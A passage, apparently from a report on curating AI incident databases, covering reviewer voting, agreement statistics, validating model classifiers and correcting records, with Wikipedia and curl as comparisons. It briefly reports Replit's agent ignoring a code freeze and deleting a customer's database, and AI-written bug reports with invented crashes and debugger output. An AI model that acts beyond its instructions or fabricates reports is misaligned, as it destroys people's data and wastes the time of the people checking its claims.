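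A false merge of this kind can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose a parent company has 40 incidents and its subsidiary has 15, with five in common. After the merge, the surviving entry has 50 incidents, and its page no longer shows which ones involved the subsidiary. The parent's total has risen by a quarter without any new incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who discover such a mistake to stop editing and preserve the affected identifiers, because recovery may require restoring data from outside the normal interface.

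A database could avoid much of this risk by keeping both entries and storing the merge as a link that an editor can remove. Visitors would still see one page and one total. A false merge would then do less harm, so editors could merge on weaker evidence. If a false merge did only twice as much harm as a missed one, the threshold would fall from 90% to 67%.

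## Combining the judgments of several reviewers

After editors attach the right reports to a record, a reviewer has to label the record with a type of harm, a severity, a sector and perhaps a cause. Two careful reviewers often choose different labels. Citizen science projects, in which members of the public help with research, face the same problem on a much larger scale. They usually ask several people the same question and combine the answers.

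### How Snapshot Serengeti counts its votes

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers classify images and other data for researchers. In one of its projects, Snapshot Serengeti, they name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. They choose from 48 species and groups, after a short tutorial and no test. The site is designed to stop showing an image when one of four things happens:

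1. The first five volunteers all answer "nothing here".
2. Ten volunteers in total answer "nothing here".
3. Ten volunteers name the same species or combination of species.
4. The image has collected 25 species classifications.

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that records the species with the most votes for each image, even without a majority. For example, an image with seven votes for wildebeest, five for buffalo and three for topi, a kind of antelope, is recorded as wildebeest.

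The researchers compared the volunteers' combined answers with experts' identifications of 3,829 randomly chosen images. The two matched on 3,750 images, or 97.9%. Individual experts matched the experts' consensus 96.6% of the time, so the untrained volunteers together did slightly better than a single expert. Both figures may be a little too high, because the researchers rechecked an image only if an expert had disagreed with the volunteers or marked it as difficult. A mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed.

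A single volunteer classified about 85% of images correctly. Accuracy rose to 90% with five volunteers, 95% with ten and about 98% with 20. If each volunteer had an 85% chance of being right on every image, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 97% of the time. The real crowd needed more people to reach that accuracy because some images are hard for everyone and people tend to confuse the same similar-looking species.

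Extra votes helped least with rare animals. The combined answers were right for every giraffe but for only 70% of jackals and half of aardwolves. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained low even with 30 volunteers. This matters for AI incidents because the unusual cases are often the ones researchers most want to find.

The votes also help to identify doubtful answers. Swanson and colleagues measured disagreement with an *evenness* score:

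E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of votes for species i, and S is the number of species that received votes. An image scores 0 if the votes are unanimous and 1 if they split equally. The image with seven, five and three votes scores 0.95. The answers were correct for 99.8% of the images that scored below 0.5, compared with 71% of those above 0.75. A project can therefore accept most answers automatically and have its experts review the rest.

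### iNaturalist's two-thirds rule

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs or recordings of wild organisms for others to identify. Under the rules in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation needs a date, a location and a photo or sound. It becomes "Research Grade" when more than two-thirds of its identifiers agree on the species. At least two people have to identify it, so two out of two or three out of four is enough, but two out of three is not. Experts get no extra weight, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*.

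iNaturalist has tested the rule several times by drawing random observations and asking experienced users to check them. In the first experiment, which iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* describes, 2% of Research Grade observations were wrong and 3% uncertain. The fourth experiment, in May 2024, again found 95% correct and brought the total checked to 12,464. Callaghan and colleagues cite a more recent one in which only 1% were wrong but 8% were uncertain.

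Common, easily recognised species raise these averages considerably. In the third experiment, accuracy was only 81% for common European fungi. After four rounds, the samples of rare species were still too small for a confident estimate, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

The checkers were not fully independent either. They could see the existing identifications, and some received observations they had identified themselves. iNaturalist told them to skip these if they still stood by their answer. But a separate check in Western Australia produced similar results. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that 50 experts re-examined plant observations and found 97% of the Research Grade ones accurate, compared with 88% of the others.

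A vote that ignores reviewers' skill also wastes information. In 2017, iNaturalist found that identifiers' track records predict whether they will be right, and its *Identification Quality Experiment Update* calls the Research Grade threshold "pretty naive". The same post warns that weighting people by reputation could turn identification into a game or leave users wondering why one observation qualified and another did not.

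### Correcting agreement for chance

Projects without an answer key often report the percentage of records on which their reviewers agree. This percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two reviewers check 100 records for whether anybody died, and each answers no for 90 of them. If they had assigned those answers at random, they would still agree on 82 records on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

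*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If the two reviewers agree on 90 records, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, as with the weighted version that the Observatory's researchers used.

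*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) provides a real example. The researchers had several language models decide whether AI incidents involved overreliance, in which people trust an AI system too much. One researcher then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' votes. The models and the researcher agreed on 78, which gives a kappa of 0.53. Each side found 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 of them were the same incidents. Anyone who compared the totals would have thought the models were perfect. (The paper describes the sample as half positive and half negative according to the models, which does not fit the figure of 37.)

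A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct. Two reviewers who had read only the Nebraska headline about "AI-authored court filings" would probably agree that AI wrote them, although the court had said only that they were "potentially" written by AI.

Language models can also agree with one another and be wrong. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models voted on how to label incidents. The project's author then reviewed 1,200 of them and overrode the models' consensus on 553, or 46%. Some of these overrides may have been mistaken, because the categories were ambiguous and nobody checked the author's decisions. Still, either the models or the author must often have been wrong, and the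 models' agreement gave no sign of this.

Small samples can also make agreement look more reliable than it is. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer classified 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. The paper calls this strong evidence that its categories are unambiguous. However, the Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%, so the two might disagree on one in seven incidents in a larger set. Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, did not rely on a kappa of 1.0 between a language model and one of their human raters, because they suspected that the labels had leaked to the rater.

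### Estimating how reliable each reviewer is

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight reviewers by skill without an answer key. They were interested in medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. Their method starts with a rough guess at the truth and improves it in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each record from the votes. A record with two yeses and one no might start as two-thirds yes.
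2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate each reviewer's error rates and how common each label is. If the guesses put 40 records at yes and a reviewer said yes to 36 of them, that reviewer recognises a yes 90% of the time.
3. Re-estimate every label, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a record's true label is j is proportional to

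pⱼ × π₁(v₁ | j) × π₂(v₂ | j) × …

where pⱼ is the share of records with label j, and πᵣ(vᵣ | j) is the probability that reviewer r gives the answer vᵣ when the truth is j.

In an invented case, three reviewers decide whether an incident caused financial loss. The method has estimated from other records that 30% of incidents cause such a loss, that reviewer A is right 90% of the time, and that B and C are each right 60% of the time. A says yes, while B and C say no.

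| | If the truth is yes | If the truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A says yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B says no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C says no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0432 | 0.0252 |

A majority vote gives "no", but the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0252), or 63%. B and C are only slightly better than a coin toss, so their two votes count for less than A's. A third reviewer like them who also said "no" would lower the probability to 53%, and a fourth would lower it to 43%.

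The method can also handle a reviewer who tends to favour one answer. For example, a reviewer might say yes to 95% of incidents with a real financial loss, but also to 40% of incidents without one. A yes from this reviewer provides little information, because it is only 2.4 times as likely when there was a loss as when there wasn't. A no is more informative, since it is 12 times as likely when there was no loss.

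The models in Baker's Durham University thesis add context to this kind of calculation by combining data on volunteers' past mistakes with when and where each species is likely to appear. An incident database could similarly start from a higher chance of financial loss when the incident involves a bank.

But the method needs many votes. If only two reviewers label each record and they disagree, there is no way to tell from the votes alone which one is less reliable. Error rates are also very uncertain for reviewers who have labeled only a few records. Someone who gets nine out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

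### When reviewers share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. Reviewers who read the same article break this assumption because they will all repeat its errors.

Suppose B and C read the same article about every incident and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. A reads other sources and is still right 90% of the time. Together, B's and C's votes contain only as much information as one vote. In the case above, the products become 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108 for yes and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.042 for no, so the correct probability of yes is 72%.

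The estimation loop would not reach this answer, because it would get the error rates wrong. B and C outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, so a first guess by majority always matches their answer. Measured against that guess, B and C appear to be right 100% of the time. A agrees with them only when all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) or all three are wrong (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), so A seems to be right only 58% of the time. The next round gives B and C even more weight, and the loop converges on their answers. It then reports with certainty that the incident caused no financial loss. Across the whole database, it reports near-certainty for labels that are wrong 40% of the time and ranks A, the best reviewer, last.

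More records would not help, because reviewers B and C would repeat the pattern in all of them. The database could instead give reviewers different sources, or test them on records whose answers are already known, such as those with a court finding. It should also hide earlier labels from reviewers, which AIR did not do for its second reviewer. Language models probably share mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same text. Three models voting on a label therefore provide less evidence than three independent reviewers, and three runs of one model provide even less.

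### CSET's two annotators

Researchers have applied some of these methods to AI incidents, though with far fewer reviewers per record. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University labelled 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) with one version of its harm taxonomy. According to the AIID's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classified each incident independently, and the classifications went through peer review and random quality checks before publication.

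The page reports how often the final label was "unclear" or "unknown", but not how often the annotators agreed, so readers can't calculate kappa.

| Question | Unclear or unknown, out of 100 incidents |
|---|---|
| Did the incident cause harm, or only nearly cause it? | 44 |
| Was it an accident, or deliberate or expected? | 24 |
| What kind of failure in the AI system caused it? | 22 |
| How severe was the harm overall? | 16 |
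| How autonomous was the system? | 10 |
| Did anybody die? | 0 |

The zero in the last row comes partly from CSET's definition, under which annotators answer "false" if there is no evidence that anybody died. This rule is reasonable for deaths, since the press rarely leaves them out, but it would work poorly for intent, because most articles contain no evidence about it either way.

### What stands behind the MIT tracker's claim

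The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of 13 types of harm in each AIID incident. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on the subject is forthcoming. But the tracker's main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

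The published evidence is a pilot study that MIT released in June 2026, which covered only ten incidents. Two experts classified each incident independently, then agreed on the labels that the researchers used to judge eight models.

| What the raters classified | Ratings | Weighted kappa between the two experts | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten types of harm | 100 | 0.31 | Several matched or beat the experts' agreement |
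| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | 0.56 | Much worse, with four of the eight below chance |
| Cause: who or what, intent and timing | 30 | Not applicable | All comfortably beat the experts' agreement |
| Risk domain (seven categories) | 10 | Not applicable | Most were close to the experts' agreement |
| Risk subdomain (24 categories) | 10 | Not applicable | The weaker ones fell short by about one incident |

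(Weighted kappa needs categories with a natural order, so the researchers used the percentage of exact matches for the last three.)

The claim that the classifier agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other is weak for severity, because the experts' own kappa was only 0.31, which researchers usually call "fair". The kappa may be low partly because most harms are rare. The experts rated each incident for ten types of harm, most of which probably did not occur, so they could have agreed on the great majority of the 100 ratings and still had a low kappa.

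Ten incidents are also too few for precise results. If a model matches the consensus on eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from 49% to 94%. MIT acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The researchers improved the results on the EU AI Act by changing the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. With all five in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. However, the clarifications came from the same ten incidents that produced the final scores, so the prompt may work less well on others. MIT plans to check this on a separate group of incidents.

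The pilot also leaves out three types of harm that the tracker now rates: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. This is a serious gap because many chatbot cases centre on psychological harm.

An earlier estimate is no more helpful, because the severity scale has since changed. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two months later, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its 0–10 scale with a 1–5 scale, on which a two-point error covers half the range instead of a fifth.

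Larger studies of other labels are more encouraging. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, two people and a language model labelled 300 records by how organisations and authorities had responded, for example with an investigation or a court case. The two people shared 66% of all the labels either had used. The model's overlap was 76% with one of them and 81% with the other. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in 100 sampled incidents. Its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is high but below the reference level they had set.

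The way people check a model's labels can make it look more accurate than it is. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers reviewed the harm labels that a model had given to 60 Reddit posts and judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They agreed on 43 posts and, after discussion, accepted 89% of the labels. But accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted, and this procedure does not measure how many labels the model missed.

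### Which questions to put to a vote

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies of what harm an incident caused from taxonomies of why it occurred. Voting works better for taxonomies of harm, because reviewers can usually find the sector and the type of harm in the sources. In the Replit case, almost any reader can see that a software company's customer lost data. Most mistakes therefore come from careless reading or a vague definition and differ from one reviewer to the next, so a second and third reviewer will catch most of the first one's mistakes.

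The articles do not establish why Replit's agent ignored the code freeze, so even ten reviewers who read them could only guess. The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's working memory, or the agent may have misread it. Finding out would take the agent's logs and probably further tests. Volunteers lack the necessary records, which the AI companies have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft EU code of practice asked AI companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root cause.

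The MIT pilot is only weak evidence against this, even though the models did best on cause, because its categories are broad. One of the three questions is whether the problem arose before or after deployment, and for incidents in the news the answer is nearly always "after". The researchers also measured exact matches on cause without correcting for chance. They told the reviewers to use only the reports, so the reviewers and models may have agreed on what an article implied without knowing whether it was true.

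Even the type of harm is sometimes missing from the sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. For 112 (8.4%), the reporting did not support a label in one of the study's two sets of harm categories. The researchers kept those incidents in the collection but left them out of that set's counts.

Reviewers of AI incidents, like auditors, therefore need to be able to answer "unclear from the sources". Swanson and colleagues recommend against offering an "I don't know" option for photographs, because volunteers in an early trial chose it too often. Their rule did little harm in the Serengeti, where experts found only 0.8% of images impossible to identify. CSET's annotators, however, could not determine intent in 24% of incidents. If they had been forced to choose and had called all of these accidents, the share of accidents would have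 risen from 72% to 96%. Reporting the unclear cases separately shows that between 4% and 28% of the incidents were deliberate or expected. iNaturalist offers a compromise. When a photo is not enough to identify the species, users can agree on the genus and vote that the identification cannot be improved. An incident reviewer could similarly record that an agent exceeded its instructions and leave the reason blank.

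For questions that suit a vote, a database needs far fewer people than the 27 who classified an average Serengeti image. Two reviewers can label each record separately, and a third can decide when they disagree. If each is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, the final label is right 94% of the time. The AIID opens roughly 50 records a month. This scheme would take about 113 readings to label them, compared with 1,350 if 27 people reviewed each record. Real accuracy would be lower, because some records are hard for everybody and reviewers often rely on the same articles. When the first two disagree, the final label is only as reliable as the third reviewer, so the third reviewer should be the most experienced.

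## Correcting records after publication

A record can be accurate when editors publish it and wrong a few months later. In *Prososki v. Regan*, for example, a record of the lawyer's denial would have needed a correction after the admission. Other records contain errors from the start, which remain until somebody notices them.

Wikipedia has far more practice at correcting published records than any incident database. Visitors can change most of its pages without an account, and the changes usually appear at once, so its volunteers have had to become good at finding and undoing bad edits.

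### One bad edit on Wikipedia

Suppose a visitor opens the article about a dam disaster and changes the death toll from 43 to 430 without giving a source. Several things can then happen:

1. The software saves the new version and keeps the old one. Anyone can compare the two in the article's public history, and an editor can restore the old version with a click or two.
2. Programs check the edit. A bot called ClueBot NG reverses obvious vandalism without waiting for a person. A scoring service called ORES helps editors evaluate changes, according to *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023). An extra zero looks like an ordinary correction, so software may well miss it.
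3. Volunteers who patrol the list of recent changes may notice that somebody without an account altered a number and gave no reason.
4. Editors can put an article on a *watchlist*, which shows them each new change to it. An editor who helped write this article may remember the right figure.
5. Whoever checks the edit compares it with the article's source. Wikipedia's rules require a published source for a disputed claim, so the editor can restore 43 without proving that 430 is false.
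6. If the visitor objects, the two can settle the matter on the article's *talk page*, where editors discuss its content in public.

On the German edition, readers would normally not see the 430 at all until a trusted editor had approved it.

The public history leaves out deleted pages. Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes* explains that researchers could study most deleted hoax articles only under a non-disclosure agreement. They could publish only 64, which other websites had copied.

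### How fast Wikipedia's editors catch errors

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long overall to reverse. A significantly smaller share of the bad edits from those periods was reversed quickly, but other editors eventually reversed the rest. The breakdowns happened independently of the study, so the bot's absence is the most likely explanation for the delay, though four periods is a small sample.

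The bot therefore affected speed more than the final result. Wikipedia had other people who could take over, some using software tools and some not. An incident database that depends heavily on one lead editor may have nobody to take over.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 hoaxes that editors of the English Wikipedia had eventually found and deleted. These were whole articles about people, places and events that never existed, which are harder to recognise than typical vandalism. Trusted editors check 80% of new articles there within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. The study measured how long each hoax lasted after that check.

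| Time since the check | Share of hoaxes that editors had flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

Nearly all the success in catching hoaxes came in the first hour. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. These figures also overstate Wikipedia's success, because they cover only the hoaxes that somebody found. The researchers ran a detection program over Wikipedia's whole history and found hoaxes that editors had missed.

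Hoaxes could survive for a long time even on pages that many people read. Most had few readers, but 24 of them each got more than 10,000 views before anybody flagged them.

To see what helped a hoax survive, the researchers compared 301 successful hoaxes with hoaxes that failed the check and with legitimate articles from the same dates. The successful hoaxes had passed the check, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

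| | Legitimate articles | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text, without links, boxes or other formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Median number of links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Name already appeared in another article | About 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

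Successful hoaxes looked much more like normal Wikipedia articles than failed ones did. Editors also wrongly flagged some genuine articles, and these tended to have little formatting, which suggests that reviewers judge partly by appearance. In an experiment, people who saw a hoax and a genuine article side by side, and could not search the web, picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also used the author's history and earlier mentions of the topic was right 86% of the time. *HOAXPEDIA* (2024) similarly found that edit histories were more useful than the text for detecting hoaxes.

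A reviewer of AI incidents should therefore give little weight to how polished a submission is, and check what the submitter has done before and whether anybody mentioned the event earlier. Those earlier mentions can also be fake. Among successful hoaxes, 24% were first mentioned on Wikipedia less than an hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5% of legitimate articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec suspect that the hoaxers often planted these mentions. Somebody could do the same to an incident database by publishing a false blog post and then submitting the link.

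### Review before publication

Some editions of Wikipedia use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits from new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 language editions in the 12 months before and after they adopted it. The researchers expected better quality but fewer contributions, and measured both against each edition's normal variation.

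The system kept bad edits from readers. The monthly number of visible bad edits from unregistered users fell by 1.8 standard deviations. But contributors did not become more careful, since the share of edits that editors later reversed hardly changed.

The system reduced participation only slightly. Edits by unregistered users fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. (The paper's text describes this result as not significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the p-value in its table, 0.003, is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625.) Registered newcomers did not edit noticeably less. The researchers also found, in data on nearly two million new users, that the system reduced their return rate by about 2% in a typical case. The 17 editions differed so much that the researchers could have missed moderate effects.

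One of those differences was the number of reviewers. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with review rights, and the median edit by an unregistered user waited two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400, and the median wait was more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has not allowed any more editions to adopt the system since 2017, partly because of the staff time it requires.

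The AIID goes further than German Wikipedia by having editors review every submission before it becomes an incident. Judging by the 17 editions, this should keep out many bad records without driving away many contributors, if the editors can keep up. But it doesn't correct records that are found to be wrong after approval.

### Corrections at the AIID and AIM

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to update a record's tags when a developer or victim becomes known. Editors should change the description only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or the role of AI. If later reporting undermines a central claim, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should pause work on the record or revise it to show the doubt. They may also reclassify or remove it.

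These are sensible rules, but they require little explanation of each change. The guide asks editors to correct errors "transparently" and to add a note if they change which event a record covers. For most other corrections the note is optional, and editors are supposed to use the notes field sparingly. There is no rule about what readers should find at a removed incident's number.

Incident pages have a "View History" link to earlier versions of the record, although the guide does not mention it. The AIID also offers its complete database for download, so a researcher with copies from January and June could compare all the records at once. The comparison might show that a developer's name had changed, but not why.

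Public edit histories make outside checks much easier. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026) used more than 1,700 hand-labelled edits to study how Wikipedia's editors handled the pages of US politicians during the 2024 election. A similar study of the AIID could test whether its editors treat records about OpenAI and Google the same way.

The AIID's guide has no set procedure for a company that objects to a record. The company can write to the editors, or publish a statement and submit it as a new report. Editors are supposed to add reports that offer a substantially different perspective, so the company's reply could appear beside the accusations. That reply is enough for a dispute about blame, but not for a company that had nothing to do with the event, because its name would stay in the developer field and the incident would still count toward its total.

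Editors could publish each objection with its date, mark the record as disputed, and have a second editor recheck the sources. An objection alone should not be enough to remove a record, because companies have reasons to deny their failures, and those with large legal departments could otherwise wear down a small group of editors.

Leaving private individuals' names out of a record avoids the need to remove them later. Atherton and McGregor prefer a general label such as "elderly scam victims" to a victim's name, unless the person is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly.

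The OECD's monitor, AIM, is harder to correct. The OECD warns that entries may contain errors and omissions, but its methodology describes no way to report them. If a newspaper retracts its story two weeks later, AIM's four-day limit keeps the retraction out of the original entry, so the summary stays the same. AIM may create a separate entry for the retraction, or discard the retraction because it describes no harm. The OECD is developing a process for public submissions, which would be a natural place to accept corrections too.

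| | Wikipedia | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a person before publication | On some pages and editions | Yes | None described |
| Public history of changes | Yes, except for deleted pages | Yes, through a link on incident pages | None described |
| Who can fix an error | Almost anyone | Editors | No procedure described |
| Where outsiders can object | Talk pages | No set procedure, but they can submit a new report | No procedure described |

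The AIID could make its corrections easier to follow by publishing a single log of changes across the database, listing the incident number, field, old and new values, date and a short reason for each change. The log would be most useful for the changes that are hardest to undo, such as merges of two companies' entries.

### Errors that survive in copies

In 2005, an anonymous Australian added a made-up god called Jar'Edo Wens to Wikipedia's coverage of Aboriginal mythology as a prank. The hoax lasted nine years, nine months and three days, according to IOL, a South African news site. By then it had spread to other websites and into books. Kumar, West and Leskovec mention a science fiction book that named a character after the god and a non-fiction book that listed him as real. Wikipedia's editors deleted the article in 2015 but had no way to recall the books.

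Copies can also make an error look better supported. Once a book lists Jar'Edo Wens, a Wikipedia editor could cite the book in the same article its author had relied on. The same can happen in incident databases. If a journalist takes a claim from an AIID record and somebody submits the resulting article, the record gains a report that looks independent but adds no evidence. Editors should check where an article got its information before counting it as confirmation.

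The MIT tracker, Russo and colleagues' matching software and *Whose Risks Count?* all rely on copies of AIID records. Atherton and McGregor warn that a download may lag behind the live site and tell editors to check the current record before acting on an old copy. Researchers should also check the current version of any record that matters to their conclusions.

Suppose a researcher downloads 1,800 records, of which 100 are wrong, and the AIID's editors correct 60 of these over the next year. The researcher's copy still contains all 100 errors. If a second researcher gets the same result from the same copy, that is not evidence that the 60 records were right. MIT would also have to rerun its model on each corrected record, or its severity ratings would describe the old version.

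A public log of corrections would let anyone with a copy of the database update their copy automatically. If an incident number is missing from a new download, editors may have withdrawn the record, or the download may be incomplete. The AIID already redirects the numbers of duplicates to the records that replaced them. It could also keep a withdrawn record's number and replace the text with a short notice, such as "Withdrawn in May 2027: no remaining evidence that AI was involved".

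### Where the comparison with Wikipedia fails

Popular Wikipedia articles have many readers who can spot an obvious mistake. If one reader in 2,000 notices and reports a certain error, an article with 2,000 views a day would get its first report after about a day on average, while a record with four views a day would wait about 500 days.

More readers would help only with errors that readers can recognise, such as a wrong date or a misspelt company name, which anyone can check against the attached reports. Readers cannot correct a mistake about why an agent ignored its instructions if the evidence is in a company's logs.

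Wikipedia's record also suggests that readers are not the main defence against hoaxes. Patrollers and others flagged 90% of the known hoaxes within an hour of the initial check, whereas thousands of ordinary readers saw some of the rest without reporting them. It would make more sense for an incident database to have people check new reports, as Wikipedia's patrollers check new articles, than to wait for readers to find errors.

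Editors could recheck each record three months and 12 months after publication, searching for court rulings, admissions, denials and retractions. The AIID opens roughly 50 records a month, so this would mean about 100 rechecks a month, or about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. Editors with less time could recheck only records with a pending lawsuit and those where AI's role is disputed, since these are the most likely to change.

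Rechecking takes time away from new work, even on Wikipedia. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that experienced editors often spend much of their time on administration and quality control, which leaves little for writing new content. An AIID editor who spends 17 hours on old records likewise can't spend that time on new ones.

### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

Generative AI makes this shortage of time worse, because a person can now produce a convincing submission in seconds. *TSM-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. The share has probably changed since then.

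Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) described language models that invent facts and references to support them. Newer models do this less, but an editor still has to open each reference to find out whether it is real. This moves work from the person who submits the text to the person who checks it.

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that English Wikipedia has set narrow conditions for using language models, organised a cleanup project and allowed *speedy deletion* of AI-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. An administrator can delete these pages without the usual discussion, which saves reviewers from spending far longer on a page than its author did. The rule does not cover AI-generated pages that their authors have carefully checked.

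These pages are hard to identify. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collected and categorised the reasons people give for identifying text as AI-written. Its list includes 24 circular reasons, such as "obvious" and "AI style". Reasons based on behaviour are more useful, such as an admission of AI use, a sudden change in somebody's writing style, and contributions in very large chunks. Like the hoax studies, this suggests looking at the person who submitted the text as well as the text itself.

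### What happened to curl

The curl project maintains free software for transferring data, which runs on billions of devices. Anyone may report a security flaw in it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project's seven-person security team handled three or four reports a week. Somebody usually replied within an hour. Several members then assessed the claim, tested any code that came with it and questioned the reporter, which could take hours or days.

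In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, later showed an example of how AI affected this process. The report was polite and confident but entirely false. It named a function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen, with invented output from a debugging tool.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

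The rewards curl paid for genuine flaws were part of the problem. In January 2026 the team received seven submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. It ended the rewards that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

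Most of the false reports then stopped, but there was still a heavy workload. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. About 15% or 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the surge in AI reports. Better AI tools and the end of the rewards probably both helped, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

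Some of the best reports came from AI. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) says that engineers at Aisle, a security company, used AI to find 35 flaws that curl has since published, more than any other group or person had found. Skilled people had backed up the findings. Stenberg therefore rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, arguing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave curl's users vulnerable.

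Accurate reports can overwhelm a team too. In late October 2026, about ten arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. If each took three hours, ten a day would require 210 hours a week, or 30 from each of the seven members, compared with about ten hours in total for 3.5 reports a week. Many were duplicates, because different people ran the same tools on the same code. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a single automated email that a scanning service run by Anthropic sent on 5 November, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low in severity. The project had signed up for the service, and the email included code to reproduce the findings.

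To cope, the team decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public and only serious ones in private. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### What this means for open incident forms

Incident databases should expect both of curl's problems, false submissions and too many true ones. The false ones may be harder for them to handle than for curl. A curl maintainer can run the code in a report and see whether the program crashes, but an AIID editor cannot rerun the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. Better AI models can test their own claims about software before submitting them. Models can also find real news articles and summarise them accurately, but no model can confirm from the outside what happened inside a company.

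Suppose an editor needs 20 minutes to establish that a submission is false. A thousand machine-written submissions a month would take 333 hours, about two full-time jobs, and would add nothing to the database. An open form could keep most of this work away from editors:

1. Require a link to a public source and a quotation from it. Software can check that the page exists and contains the quotation before an editor sees the submission.
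2. Search for existing records automatically and show the submitter the closest matches. Many people will use similar tools to find the same articles, so duplicates will probably be the most common problem.
3. Limit how many submissions a new contributor can have waiting at once, and raise the limit as editors accept more of them.
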